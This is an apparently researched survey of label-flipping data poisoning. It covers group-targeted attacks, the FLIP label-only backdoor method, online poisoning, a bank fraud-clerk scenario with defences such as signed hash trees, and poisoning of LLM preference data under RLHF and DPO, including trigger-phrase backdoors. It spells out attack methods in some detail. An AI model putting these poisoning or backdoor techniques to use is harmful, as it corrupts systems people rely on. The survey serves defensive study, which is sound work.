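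Some attacks needed very few records. Adding 29 mislabelled images to 7,000 lowered one group's accuracy by 50 percentage points in a model that guesses gender from photographs of faces. Jagielski and colleagues tested CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, by adding as many mislabelled images as the targeted group had members. Accuracy fell by an average of 61.6 points in the five worst-hit groups and by 1.3 points on other images.

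These are the worst results among many groups, and a typical group would suffer less. The face group was also small, with probably only about 25 members in the test set. When only the last layers of the language model BERT were retrained on film reviews, even the worst-hit group lost less than 5 points at the same poisoning rate. Knowing the victim's model also helped the attacker. When the attacker formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different type of network from the victim's, the damage dropped to about 16 points.

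Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, tested the effect of flipping labels already in the training set. They ran 1,626 experiments on income records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. On the comments, their strongest attack changed two-thirds of the labels in a group. For a group of 314 harmless comments about Buddhists, this lowered the accuracy of the smallest version of BERT by only 2 points and that of a medium-sized version by 82 points.

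Larger models were generally more vulnerable, probably because they can learn a separate rule for a small group. Model size hardly mattered for large groups, because there were enough false labels to affect any of the models. The smallest groups were hard to poison in models of any size, and among the comments they lost only about 4 points on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models did not apply what they learned from the false labels to the rest of the group.

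### A proof that some attacks have no defence

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no training method can withstand an attack on a group. Suppose n records fall into k separate groups. The training method must give every member of a group the same answer, and it uses the group's majority label.

The smallest group contains at most n/k records. The attacker adds a copy of each of its records with the opposite label. The group then holds equal numbers of true and false labels, and nothing in the data shows which are which. If the copies had been genuine and the originals false, the training set would look exactly the same. Any rule that picks the right answer in one of these cases picks the wrong answer in the other. (Strictly, exact copies produce only a tie, and the attacker may need one more record to be sure of reversing the answer.)

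The attack can be much smaller than n/k if the groups differ in size. Suppose there are 1,000 records in five groups, and the smallest group makes up 1% of the population the records come from. The n/k limit is 200 added records, but 20 are enough with more than 99% probability.

Gupta and colleagues proved a similar result for changes to stored labels. If all the labels in a group agree, the attacker has to change slightly more than half of them. The gift-card segment also fits the assumptions about how the model decides, but its labels were already split, so 21 changes were enough to reverse the majority.

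The impossibility proof concerns only the smallest group. Reversing a group of 100,000 consistently labelled payments would still take about 100,000 added records or 50,000 changed labels.

It also assumes that a model classifies a group using only that group's labels, whereas real models are also influenced by similar records outside the group. Jagielski and colleagues never reduced a group's accuracy to zero, even when they added two mislabelled records for every genuine one. The effect is clearer in *Fragile Giants*, where the model's answers for the smallest groups should have been the easiest to reverse but mostly remained those that the rest of the data supported.

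The proof applies only to defences that rely solely on the training data. A bank with a trusted test set that includes gift-card purchases can see when the model starts misclassifying them. A log of who changed each label also helps the bank tell true labels from false ones. Jagielski and colleagues accept that carefully checked data could reveal an attack, but point out that the owner would have to know which groups to check.

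Without such outside information, an automatic defence can help the attacker. In a small artificial example, Jagielski and colleagues added 30 mislabelled records to a group of 20, then applied a defence that repeatedly discards the records the model fits worst. Because most of the group was now mislabelled, the defence discarded genuine records.

### Searching for the most harmful labels

So far the attacker has chosen a target and then changed labels within it more or less at random. A more ambitious attacker would look for the best possible set of changes. Let y′ be the altered list of labels and m the number of changes the attacker can afford. The problem is then to

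choose y′ to maximise harm(θ(y′)), with at most m labels changed,

where θ(y′) = the parameters that minimise the average training loss on y′

Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another. To score a choice of labels, the attacker has to work out what model the owner's training would produce from them. The attacker can measure harm as the loss on correctly labelled test records, for an indiscriminate attack, or as the probability of a wrong answer on one chosen payment, for a targeted one. Biggio and colleagues (2011) and Xiao and colleagues studied early versions of the problem for support vector machines.

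An attacker can't try every option, because there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose just 50 labels out of 1,000. The influence formula is one shortcut. *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* (Chang, Dobbie and Wicker, 2023) describes another, for attacks on overall accuracy. The method chooses labels that the poisoned model would fit well but the original model fits badly, so that the two models differ as much as possible. The attacker normally can't see the test data, so they use the training data instead.

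If the predictions of both models are treated as fixed, each label contributes a separate amount to this goal. The search then becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. If the only constraint is a limit on the number of changes, the attacker only has to sort the labels by how much changing each one would gain, then change those at the top. This is an approximation, because the poisoned model's predictions depend on the labels the attacker picks. Chang and colleagues also warn that the altered data may look like an unusually easy problem, so a good fit to the training labels may give the model's owner false confidence.

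In some models, the score for a test record is a weighted sum of the training labels, so each label change moves the score by a known amount, whatever else changes. To change a single prediction with the fewest label changes, an attacker can sort the possible changes by their effect and make them in order until the prediction changes. This is how Yang, Xu and Yu searched, but with exact effects instead of estimates. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* includes a proof that no smaller set would work, because any smaller set moves the score no further than the same number of changes from the top of the list, and those are not enough to change the prediction.

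Other work starts from systems in which many computers train a model together. Each computer calculates a gradient from its own records, and a central server averages the gradients to update the model. A malicious participant who can send any gradient they choose can wreck the training. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) asked how much of this damage a participant could do by changing only labels.

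In logistic regression, the attacker can use each record's features to calculate how far changing its label would push the model away from the direction of honest training, then change the labels that would push it furthest. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this does the most harm in a single training step, though not necessarily over a whole training run.

In tests of the method on pairs of classes (handwritten zeros and ones, aeroplanes and cars), changing 0.1% of the labels lowered accuracy by around 6%, and changing 25% left the model no better than guessing. With ten classes, changing 5% lowered accuracy by 10% to 19%. For a given number of changes, the attacker did better when choosing a few labels to change from many records than when changing every label in a small set, because a wider choice of records offers more directions in which to push the model.

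The 0.1% figure applies to each pass through the training data. The attacker saw the model's current parameters on each of 200 passes and chose a new set of labels to change every time. In the test with aeroplanes and cars, which used 5,000 training images, this allowed five changes per pass and 1,000 over the whole run. A participant who keeps sending new data to a shared model might be able to do this. The bank's clerk could not, because the clerk alters a stored table once and then waits for the monthly retraining.

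### Backdoors made from labels alone

Some attackers plant a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when the input carries a pattern they chose, called the trigger. They usually do this by adding the trigger to some training images and giving those images the label they want. Khan and Abusaqer used a white square of three by three pixels as the trigger. With 5% of the training images altered, at least 96.67% of test images from other classes received the attacker's chosen label when they carried the square, a share called the attack success rate. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.7 percentage points.

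That recipe requires access to the images as well as their labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that changing the labels alone can make a model respond to a trigger that is absent from its training images, so an owner who controls the images is still at risk. Their method, FLIP, works in three steps.

1. The attacker privately trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, using images that carry the trigger, and saves its parameters at many points during training.
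2. The attacker looks for labels that would make clean images have the same effect. Starting from one of the saved points, the program takes one training step with the triggered images and a separate step with clean images and adjustable labels. It then adjusts the labels to bring the two results closer together. At this stage the labels are "soft", which means that an image can be, say, 70% truck and 30% deer.
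3. The attacker turns the soft labels into ordinary ones. The program ranks the images by how strongly their soft labels favour a wrong class over the right one. The attacker then changes the labels at the top of the list and leaves the others alone.

In step 2, the program minimises

‖θ_trigger − θ_labels‖² / ‖θ_trigger − θ_start‖²

where θ_start is the saved point and the other two are the parameters after each of the two steps. The top line is the squared distance between the two results. Dividing by the squared length of the triggered step keeps the large steps early in training from dominating. If the distance were zero at every step, training on the clean images with the soft labels would reproduce the backdoored model exactly.

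Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image, and the attacker wanted trucks with this pattern to be classified as deer. The table shows average results over ten runs for ResNet-32, a 32-layer neural network for images.

| Labels changed | Poisoning rate | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
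| 0 | 0% | 92.38% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.26% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.09% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.73% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.68% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.87% | 99.8% |

To produce a working backdoor, relabelling random trucks as deer took roughly ten times as many changes as optimised relabelling. Choosing the images that most resembled the trigger pixel by pixel also took roughly ten times as many.

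In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, a study of how to find such labels before training, Dey and Islam (2026) repeated the test with 1,500 changes and got an attack success rate of 99.73%, with 89.47% accuracy on clean images. They found that 1,297 of the changes were to images of trucks, or 26% of the 5,000 truck images in the training set. FLIP does not require the changes to fall on one class, so this concentration came from its search.

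FLIP was less successful in other conditions. With 1,500 changed labels and a trigger of three altered pixels, the success rate was 29.9%. With the wave pattern and another network, VGG-19, it was 69.5%. For another trigger, black and white patches in the corners of the image, Jha and colleagues reported 99.9%, but Dey and Islam got only 32.4%, in a single run. The gap may arise because Dey and Islam's trigger altered only nine pixels, the size of one patch, while the original has a patch in all four corners.

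The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the owner trains the model. Labels designed with ResNet-32 had a 98% success rate against a related network, ResNet-18, but the rate was only 40% when the owner retrained just the last layer of a large network already trained on other images. Knowing the training images mattered more than knowing the network, and the attack weakened as the attacker saw fewer of those images.

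An attacker who controls a "teacher" model can also use a version of FLIP to pass a backdoor to a new "student" model that learns from the teacher's answers. Training a student this way is a common shortcut, and people had regarded it as a protection against backdoors. When Jha and colleagues gave the teacher an ordinary backdoor, the student's attack success rate was only 0.2%. The backdoor did pass to the student when they used FLIP to design the teacher's soft labels, which allow finer adjustments than ordinary labels.

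All these experiments used images, so they do not show whether changing labels alone could plant a similar backdoor in a model trained on a table of transactions. To use such a backdoor against a bank, a thief would need a trigger that can be built into a payment, such as an unusual amount, and would still have to include it in each payment meant to exploit the backdoor.

### When a small poisoning rate is enough

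An attack's effect is hard to predict from its poisoning rate alone. It helps to compare that rate with the share of false labels in the class or group the attack affects.

| Experiment | False labels | Share of training records | Share of the affected class or group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to digits, logistic regression (Khan and Abusaqer) | 400 | 5% | about 5% of every class | Accuracy down 2.4 points |
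| Trucks as cars (*Poisoned Acoustics*) | 48 | about 0.7% | 26% | 95.7% of trucks classed as cars, cause uncertain |
| Group of faces (Jagielski and colleagues) | 29 added | 0.4% | 50% | Group accuracy down 50 points |
| FLIP, wave trigger (Jha and colleagues) | 1,500 | 3% | 26% of trucks | 99.8% attack success |

The targeted attacks that changed a small share of all labels still changed a large share of the relevant ones, from a quarter to a half. A small overall poisoning rate can therefore be enough when the target is a small part of the data and the attacker can choose which labels to change. The model must also be flexible enough to treat the target differently from the data around it. If it isn't, changing even two-thirds of a group's labels may have almost no effect, as happened with the smallest BERT model and the comments about Buddhists.

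Changing a small share of the labels is usually not enough to ruin a model's overall performance. With 20% of its training labels wrong at random, logistic regression still classified 83% of digits correctly. Optimised changes do more damage per label, but the most dramatic result at a low rate, from El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, required an attacker who could watch the training and choose the changes again on every pass.

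Adding more data lowers the poisoning rate but does not necessarily make the model safer. If the bank doubled its training set without adding any gift-card purchases from that shop, the attacker's 21 changes would fall from 0.021% of the data to about 0.01%, but the attacker would still get the purchases approved. To raise the number of changes needed, the bank would have to add correctly labelled purchases of the same kind. This makes new types of fraud a particular problem, because the bank has only a few labelled examples of them at first.

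## How false labels enter a retraining pipeline

In experiments on label flipping, the attacker can already change labels. In practice, an attacker must first gain access to them, and how hard that is depends on where the labels come from and who handles them before training.

### Where labels come from

Labels from the public are the easiest to falsify. An email service that lets users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam" can train its filter on those labels, and anyone with an account can submit false ones. In *Attacks against machine learning*, a survey based on his anti-abuse work at Google, Bursztein (2018) advises services to limit how many training examples each user can contribute. With a limit of five reports per account, an attacker would need 200 accounts to submit 1,000 false labels. However, Bursztein also describes an active black market in accounts and internet addresses,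 which such limits have encouraged. The service can record which account made each report, but the account may be fake or stolen.

Companies also pay people to label records, often through crowd-work websites or annotation firms. Some of these workers compare two answers from a language model instead of sorting records into classes. A worker who gives false answers risks little more than losing the job, but normally labels only the records the firm hands out. A supervisor at the firm, or an intruder in its systems, can change far more labels. If the firm delivers only the final labels, without worker IDs, the customer can't trace a false label to a person.

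Sometimes another program assigns the labels. For malware, Vassilev and colleagues describe platforms where attackers can submit files, which antivirus programs or other outside methods then label. An attacker can't choose the label directly but, with technical skill, can design a file that the program mislabels. The platform may keep the file and the time of submission, but no log will show a change to the label, because the database stores the wrong label exactly as the program assigned it.

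Other labels depend on later events. A bank learns of a fraud when the cardholder disputes the payment, and a hospital learns whether a scan showed cancer when a pathologist examines the tissue. Outsiders can cause some of these events. For example, a customer can dispute a purchase they made themselves, so that the bank labels it "fraud". Each such label requires a real purchase and is tied to a named account, so producing hundreds is expensive. It is harder for an outsider to get a real fraud labelled "legitimate", because they would have to keep the victim from complaining. A disputes clerk can do it by closing the complaint as unfounded, but this normally leaves an entry under the clerk's name. Similarly, whoever enters the diagnosis at the hospital can falsify the label.

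Finally, an attacker can change labels while they are stored in databases and files before training. The attacker could be an employee or someone who has broken into a supplier's systems. *Poisoned Acoustics* rates annotation files, manifests (lists of the records to use) and the files that divide records between training and testing as highly exposed to label flipping. Anyone who can edit these files can change thousands of labels with one command and choose exactly which ones. A database may log the edit, but an ordinary file may show only when someone last saved it. An investigator is unlikely to learn much from the trained model either. The AI policy researcher Banerjee warns that poisoned training examples can leave "no obvious fingerprints" in it.

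### What repeated retraining adds

Monthly retraining lets the clerk spread the label changes out so that no single month looks unusual. After each update, an accomplice can try a gift-card purchase, and the clerk can change more labels if the bank declines it.

The damage can also grow without further effort from the attacker if the current model helps label the next batch. Suppose the bank receives 200 gift-card purchases from the same online shop every month, of which 120 are fraudulent, and retrains on the latest month alone. In the first month, investigators label all 200. After that, they label a random 40 each month, and the model labels the other 160 "fraud" if it estimates the probability of fraud to be above 0.5 and "legitimate" otherwise. The attacker changes 21 labels in the first month and none later.

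| Month | Fraud labels without the attack | Fraud labels with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 99 of 200 (49.5%) |
| 2 | 184 of 200 (92%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| 3 | 184 of 200 (92%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

With or without the attack, about 24 of the 40 purchases checked in the second month are frauds. Without the attack, the model labels the other 160 "fraud", which is also wrong for many of them. After the attack, it labels all 160 "legitimate", so the 21 false labels have led to 96 more. The error continues every month. Investigators would have to check about 167 of the 200 purchases to reverse it, because the model needs more than 100 fraud labels and only 60% of the purchases they check are frauds.

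The error grows because the bank labels the unchecked purchases "legitimate" even though the model estimates a 49.5% probability that each is fraud. If the bank instead labelled 49.5% of them "fraud", the second month would have about 103 fraud labels and the next model would block the purchases again.

The fraud system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described has a milder version of this loop. It treats undisputed payments as legitimate, so a fraud that the model misses can become a false label in the next model's training data. Cardholders' complaints limit the effect.

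### How long a false label acts

The effect of a false label also depends on which data the bank keeps. A sliding window contains only recent records, such as those from the latest 12 months, while a growing archive contains all of them. A bank that continues training from a checkpoint may use only the newest records.

Suppose investigators correctly label all gift-card purchases for a year. The clerk then changes 70 of the 120 fraud labels each month for four months and stops. For the checkpoint, assume each update moves the model's fraud probability for these purchases 30% of the way towards the share of fraud labels in the newest month.

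| Training data | Monthly models that approve the purchases |
|---|---|
| Latest 12 months | Months 4 to 12 |
| Everything since a year before the attack | None |
| Checkpoint plus the latest month | Months 1 to 6 |

With the sliding window, the attack succeeds in the fourth month, when 1,160 of 2,400 labels are "fraud". It keeps working for eight months after the clerk stops, until the first altered month drops out of the window.

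In the fourth month, 1,640 of the 3,200 purchases in the growing archive are still labeled as fraud, so the bank keeps blocking such purchases. A fifth month of changes would get them approved. The false labels also stay in the archive permanently, which makes any later attack easier. The archive offers no such protection against a new kind of fraud, because there are no old labels to dilute the false ones.

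Continued training gives the quickest result, with the fraud probability falling from 0.60 to 0.495 in the first month. After the attack stops, each month of correct labels removes 30% of the remaining shift, as long as new gift-card purchases keep arriving. If the shop closes for a year, its parameter may barely move, and the model could still approve the purchases when the shop reopens.

Studies of backdoors give mixed evidence on whether later training removes what a model has learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes work by the AI company Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors from language models. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors designed to survive when the owner retrains a model's last few layers on clean data. They also report that when many computers train a shared model, most backdoors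 fade unless the malicious participants take part regularly. The effects of false labels on common payments will probably fade faster than backdoors, because ordinary training data rarely include a backdoor's trigger.

### Choosing each change after seeing the last

Online poisoning is an attack on a model that learns from records as they arrive. The attacker has to decide what to change now without knowing what data will come later. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) started this line of work and found that attackers who took the order of the data into account did much better than those who ignored it. But it assumed the attacker knew all future records.

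Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped that assumption. In their version, the attacker sees the current model θₜ and the next training record zₜ at each step t, and replaces the record with an altered one, aₜ. The attacker tries to minimise

the sum over all steps t of γᵗ × [λ × gap(θₜ) + cost(zₜ, aₜ)]

The gap is the distance between the current model and the one the attacker wants, and the penalty grows with the size of the alteration. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the gap compared with the penalty. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count less. This is a Markov decision process, a problem in which the next situation depends only on the present one, the action taken and chance.

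The attacker can use the records seen so far to predict later ones. One of Zhang and colleagues' methods plans several changes ahead, makes only the first, and plans again when the next record arrives. They proved that the attacker's loss from not knowing the true mix of data is at most proportional to the error in the estimated mix. This guarantee is weak for an attacker who plans far ahead. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the bound is uninformative unless the total error is below about 0.01.

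Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied attackers who can change only labels. Their labels are numbers, so an attacker can move one part of the way towards the desired answer or even past it. In the simplest case, a linear model learns from very large batches, and every label in a batch moves by the same proportion. The model settles at a fraction

d = 1/(1 + C)

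of the way from the correct answers to the attacker's, where C is the price that the attacker puts on altering labels. If the attacker wants every answer reversed, accuracy stays perfect while d is below one half and drops to zero once d passes it, at C = 1. An owner who watches only accuracy would get no warning as the model approached that point.

Smaller batches helped the attacker. At C = 1, the formula for an attacker who looks only one step ahead gives d = 0.55 for batches of ten records and d = 0.75 for single records. With one record at a time, the attacker can fit each change to that record instead of using an average for the batch.

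In Margiotta and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who planned one step ahead did almost as well as one who knew the whole future. Zhang and colleagues had found that a similar short-sighted attack did poorly compared with their own. The results may differ because Margiotta and colleagues' attacker tuned the weight given to the next step in advance. Margiotta and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped suddenly when they attacked four kinds of image classifier, using handwritten ones and sevens or photographs of cats and dogs.

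Correct labels from a source the attacker can't reach limit the damage. In large batches, restricting the attacker to half the records has the same effect as doubling C. The limit is stricter when a label can only be "fraud" or "legitimate", because the attacker can't move it past the opposite answer. In the linear model, reversing a random 40% of the labels gives d = 0.4, which is not enough to reverse the predictions, but a targeted attacker can still reverse more than half of the labels within a small group.

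Margiotta and colleagues ran most of their simulations for 100,000 batches, with an attacker who could see the model's parameters. The clerk gets 12 retraining rounds a year and sees little more than approvals and refusals. The results are therefore more relevant to systems that learn continuously from users than to a bank that retrains monthly.

### Real attacks and demonstrations

The clearest real attempts to poison a model through labels targeted Gmail. Bursztein wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked large amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but he does not say whether any got more spam through the filter. Attacks on the same filter around 2016 used new emails as well as labels.

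False labels have spread from one antivirus company to another. According to Kaspersky Lab (2015), an unknown source uploaded bad files in 2012 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and several companies' products then flagged harmless files as malicious. In August 2015, Reuters reported that former employees had accused Kaspersky itself of using this method against rivals. They said its engineers had added bad code to a common program and submitted it anonymously, hoping rivals would flag the clean version too. Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* summarises a related accusation that Kaspersky had deliberately misclassified legitimate files because competitors copied its verdicts.

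Kaspersky denied the accusations and said it had been a victim. The head of its Russian competitor Dr.Web told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors who accepted rivals' verdicts without checking them. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible for the 2012 uploads. The attackers altered files to produce false labels, but the accounts don't show that retraining a model introduced the errors into any company's product.

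Other real attacks poisoned data without changing its labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe one in which someone submitted many similar samples of one family of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files) and caused VirusTotal to misclassify that family. They also describe Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations. In 2016, users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

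There appears to be no well-documented case of an attacker altering a working model by changing labels alone. The Gmail attempts come closest, but their effect is unknown. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a few altered labels look like ordinary mistakes and a company that discovers an attack has little reason to publicise it.

Researchers have shown much more under controlled conditions, though often with other kinds of data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the spam filter SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Their messages were correctly labeled as spam but contained many words from legitimate email, so the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam.

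Industrial plants use detectors that learn how sensor readings normally behave and raise an alarm when that behaviour changes. Owners often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, because normal behaviour drifts. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested one such detector on a standard dataset from a water-treatment test plant and found that it resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reported two new methods that succeeded on both artificial and real data. The attacker fakes readings from sensors they control during retraining, without changing any labels, so that the detector later misses a real attack. The earlier result shows only that one detector withstood the methods used against it.

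Poisoned data also threatens language models. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. The warning concerns coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, and the data used to train them further after their initial training. This data usually consists of example tasks and responses, so the danger is wider than label flipping. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) cites a study in which 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. That study was also a demonstration, and the researchers altered documents rather than labels.

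### Controlling who can change a label

A bank can make the clerk's attack harder by separating duties. The person who decides a dispute should not be able to choose which disputes to handle or edit the training table. If the bank assigned disputes at random among ten clerks, each would handle about 12 of the month's 120 gift-card frauds, so making the 21 changes needed to get the purchases approved that month would take two clerks working together.

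In double labelling, two people label each record independently, and a third decides if they disagree. Suppose 2 of an annotation firm's 100 workers are working for an attacker. If each record goes to one worker at random, those two control the labels of 1 record in 50. If each record goes to two workers, the attacker's two workers are both assigned the same record only about once in 4,950 records. Double labelling roughly doubles the cost of labelling, and it fails if the workers share a source of error, such as a chatbot they all ask for answers.

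The bank should also record who supplied each label and when, and keep the old value after any correction. If one worker turns out to be dishonest, the bank can then recheck that worker's labels without discarding everyone else's. The bank can also use these records to run statistical checks on individual workers and, if it needs to restore an earlier model, to find one that predates the false labels.

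None of this stops someone from editing the stored file later. To detect such edits, the bank can use a hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data changes even slightly. A signed manifest is a list of the records, labels and hashes with a digital signature from the person responsible for the data. Only someone with that person's secret key can make a valid signature.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, reduces a whole dataset to one hash. *Poisoned Acoustics* proposes the following procedure:

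1. For each record, a program computes a hash from its identifier, its label and the hashes of its files.
2. The program combines these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left.
3. The owner signs the root and can also publish it in a log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.
4. Before training, another program recomputes the root and stops if it differs from the signed one.

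Changing any label in a hash tree changes the root hash. A program needs only about 20 other hashes to check that one record belongs to a signed set of a million, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it.

A matching hash shows that a label hasn't changed since the owner signed it, but not that the label was right when it was signed. If the clerk closes a genuine complaint as unfounded before the bank signs the month's data, the signature will protect the false label. Signatures also depend on who controls the signing process. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes attackers who hijacked publishing credentials in June 2026 and released malicious software packages that carried integrity signatures. *Poisoned Acoustics* therefore goes too far in describing cryptographic checks of this kind as the only reliable defences.

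Labels also change for good reasons. A cardholder may dispute a payment after the bank has signed that month's data, and the bank then has to correct the label and sign a new version. If the bank signs corrections automatically, an attacker who can enter a false one will get a valid signature for it. Someone other than the person who entered a correction needs to approve it before the bank signs, preferably after checking the customer's complaint or other original evidence.

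## Changed preference labels in language models

A bank usually learns eventually whether a payment was fraudulent, but often no later fact shows which of a chatbot's two answers to the same question is better. Developers therefore ask a judge to choose the better answer, and they use that choice as a training label. Someone who changes these choices can alter a language model much as the disputes clerk alters the fraud screen.

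### A choice between two answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and, after that, on preferences. To record a preference, a judge sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The record is the prompt with both answers, and the label is the judge's pick, so flipping the label marks the rejected answer as the better one.

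In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. They usually assume that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The loss for each pair is

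loss = −ln P(winner preferred to loser)

Suppose the reward model scores answer A two points above answer B. The loss is 0.13 if the label is A and 2.13 if an attacker swaps it, so the swap raises the loss by exactly the gap between the scores. The swap also changes the gradient, but that change doesn't depend on the gap. If the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the swap adds A's features minus B's to the gradient, just as a changed fraud label adds the payment's features.

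As with the gift-card purchases, reversing a result usually takes several false labels. If ten judges compare A and B and eight prefer A, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(8/2), or 1.39. Swapping four of those eight labels changes the gap to ln(4/6), or −0.41, and the reward model now ranks B above A. Most collections have only one or a few judgements per pair, but comparisons between similar answers have much the same effect as repeated judgements of one pair.

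### From a false score to a changed model

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with weight β keeps the model close to its starting point. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give the ideal result of this training, which implies that

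odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

If β is 0.5 and false labels add 2 points to a harmful answer's score, the answer's odds are e⁴, or about 55, times what they would have been with correct labels. An answer that would have been 1,000 times less likely than the alternative is then only about 18 times less likely.

Real training can fall well short of this. The model earns rewards only for answers it writes during training, so an answer it almost never writes may never receive its inflated score. *RLHFPoison* (2023), an early study of models with up to 13 billion parameters, similarly explains that its results were limited because the attack altered the reward model's training data and had no direct influence on the reinforcement learning.

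Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses the same loss, but replaces each answer's score with

β × ln(probability of the answer now / probability at the start)

A swapped pair directly trains the language model to make the worse answer more likely relative to the better one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that, for a simplified language model, each swap shifts the gradient by a fixed amount throughout training, so an attacker can calculate its effect in advance. In a neural network, the shift changes as the parameters change.

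### Ninety comparisons out of 30,000

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known result on flipped preferences. The attacker in the paper can flip a limited number of labels but can't alter the answers or add new pairs. This could be a crowd worker, someone who bribes crowd workers, or someone whose malware submits false choices from a worker's computer. The attacker aims to promote or demote a chosen target, such as a particular answer.

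The researchers tried two ways of choosing which labels to flip. One used gradients to search for the most harmful flips, but it was too slow for a language model. In the other, much simpler method, an attacker who wants to promote a target flips the labels on comparisons in which the losing answer resembles that target.

They measured success as the share of alternatives that the target matched or outscored under the poisoned reward model. For promotion, they made the task hard by picking the target that the clean reward model scored lowest. The table shows their best promotion attacks.

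| Domain | What the judges compared | Labels flipped | Success on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alignment | Answers to prompts, by harmfulness | 0.3% | 100% |
| Simulated robots | Short sequences of movement | 10% | Just over 50% to about 90% |
| Atari video games | Short sequences of play | 5% | Up to nearly 50% |
| Product recommendations | Amazon customers' comments | 5% | 100% |

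In the robot and recommendation data, the ratings or simulator scores stood in for human judges.

The reward model for safety alignment was built on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The data held about 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3% is roughly 90 flipped labels. This was enough because the same or similar answers appeared in many comparisons, which let the attacker flip most of the evidence about the target. The overall accuracy of the reward model barely changed.

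The 100% figure describes the reward model in a single run. It does not mean that a chatbot gave harmful answers to every prompt. Wu and colleagues also trained a language model with poisoned reward models. The target answer was chosen at random, and the language model had originally picked it less than 1% of the time. After training, it picked the target 93% of the time when 1% of the labels had been flipped, and 99% of the time when 5% had been flipped. They reported no result for the language model with 0.3% of the labels flipped.

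Such an attack may need only a few annotators. The full safety collection contains about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, so four of them could poison nearly 6% of it. An attacker may also be able to get the same result with fewer flipped labels. Kusaka and colleagues showed that different sets of labels can produce the same reward model, which lets an attacker drop flips whose effects cancel out. The reduction is largest when the reward model uses few features compared with the number of pairs.

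### Triggers and votes

Experiments since then have tested language models more directly, often with backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They added the phrase to randomly chosen prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. This attack changes the prompts as well as the labels, unlike the label-only backdoors in image models.

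On the smallest model, Sanderson and colleagues got a 100% attack success rate under DPO by poisoning 2% of the pairs, and poisoning less did not reach 100%. With a reward model and reinforcement learning, even 5% had no meaningful effect. Wu and colleagues had 93% success after flipping only 1%, possibly because they chose the most useful labels and promoted one known answer, while Sanderson and colleagues poisoned random pairs and wanted harmful answers to new questions.

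An attacker who also tampered with the earlier fine-tuning data did much better. Sanderson and colleagues altered about 22 (0.5%) of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Preference training on unpoisoned pairs then reduced the attack success rate to almost zero, but poisoning no more than 1% of the pairs brought the rate to nearly 100%. Training on unpoisoned pairs had apparently suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.

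When developers train a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, an attacker may need only an ordinary account to poison the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a user who asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives the false one a thumbs-up when it appears. This attack adds new records with misleading labels instead of changing stored ones.

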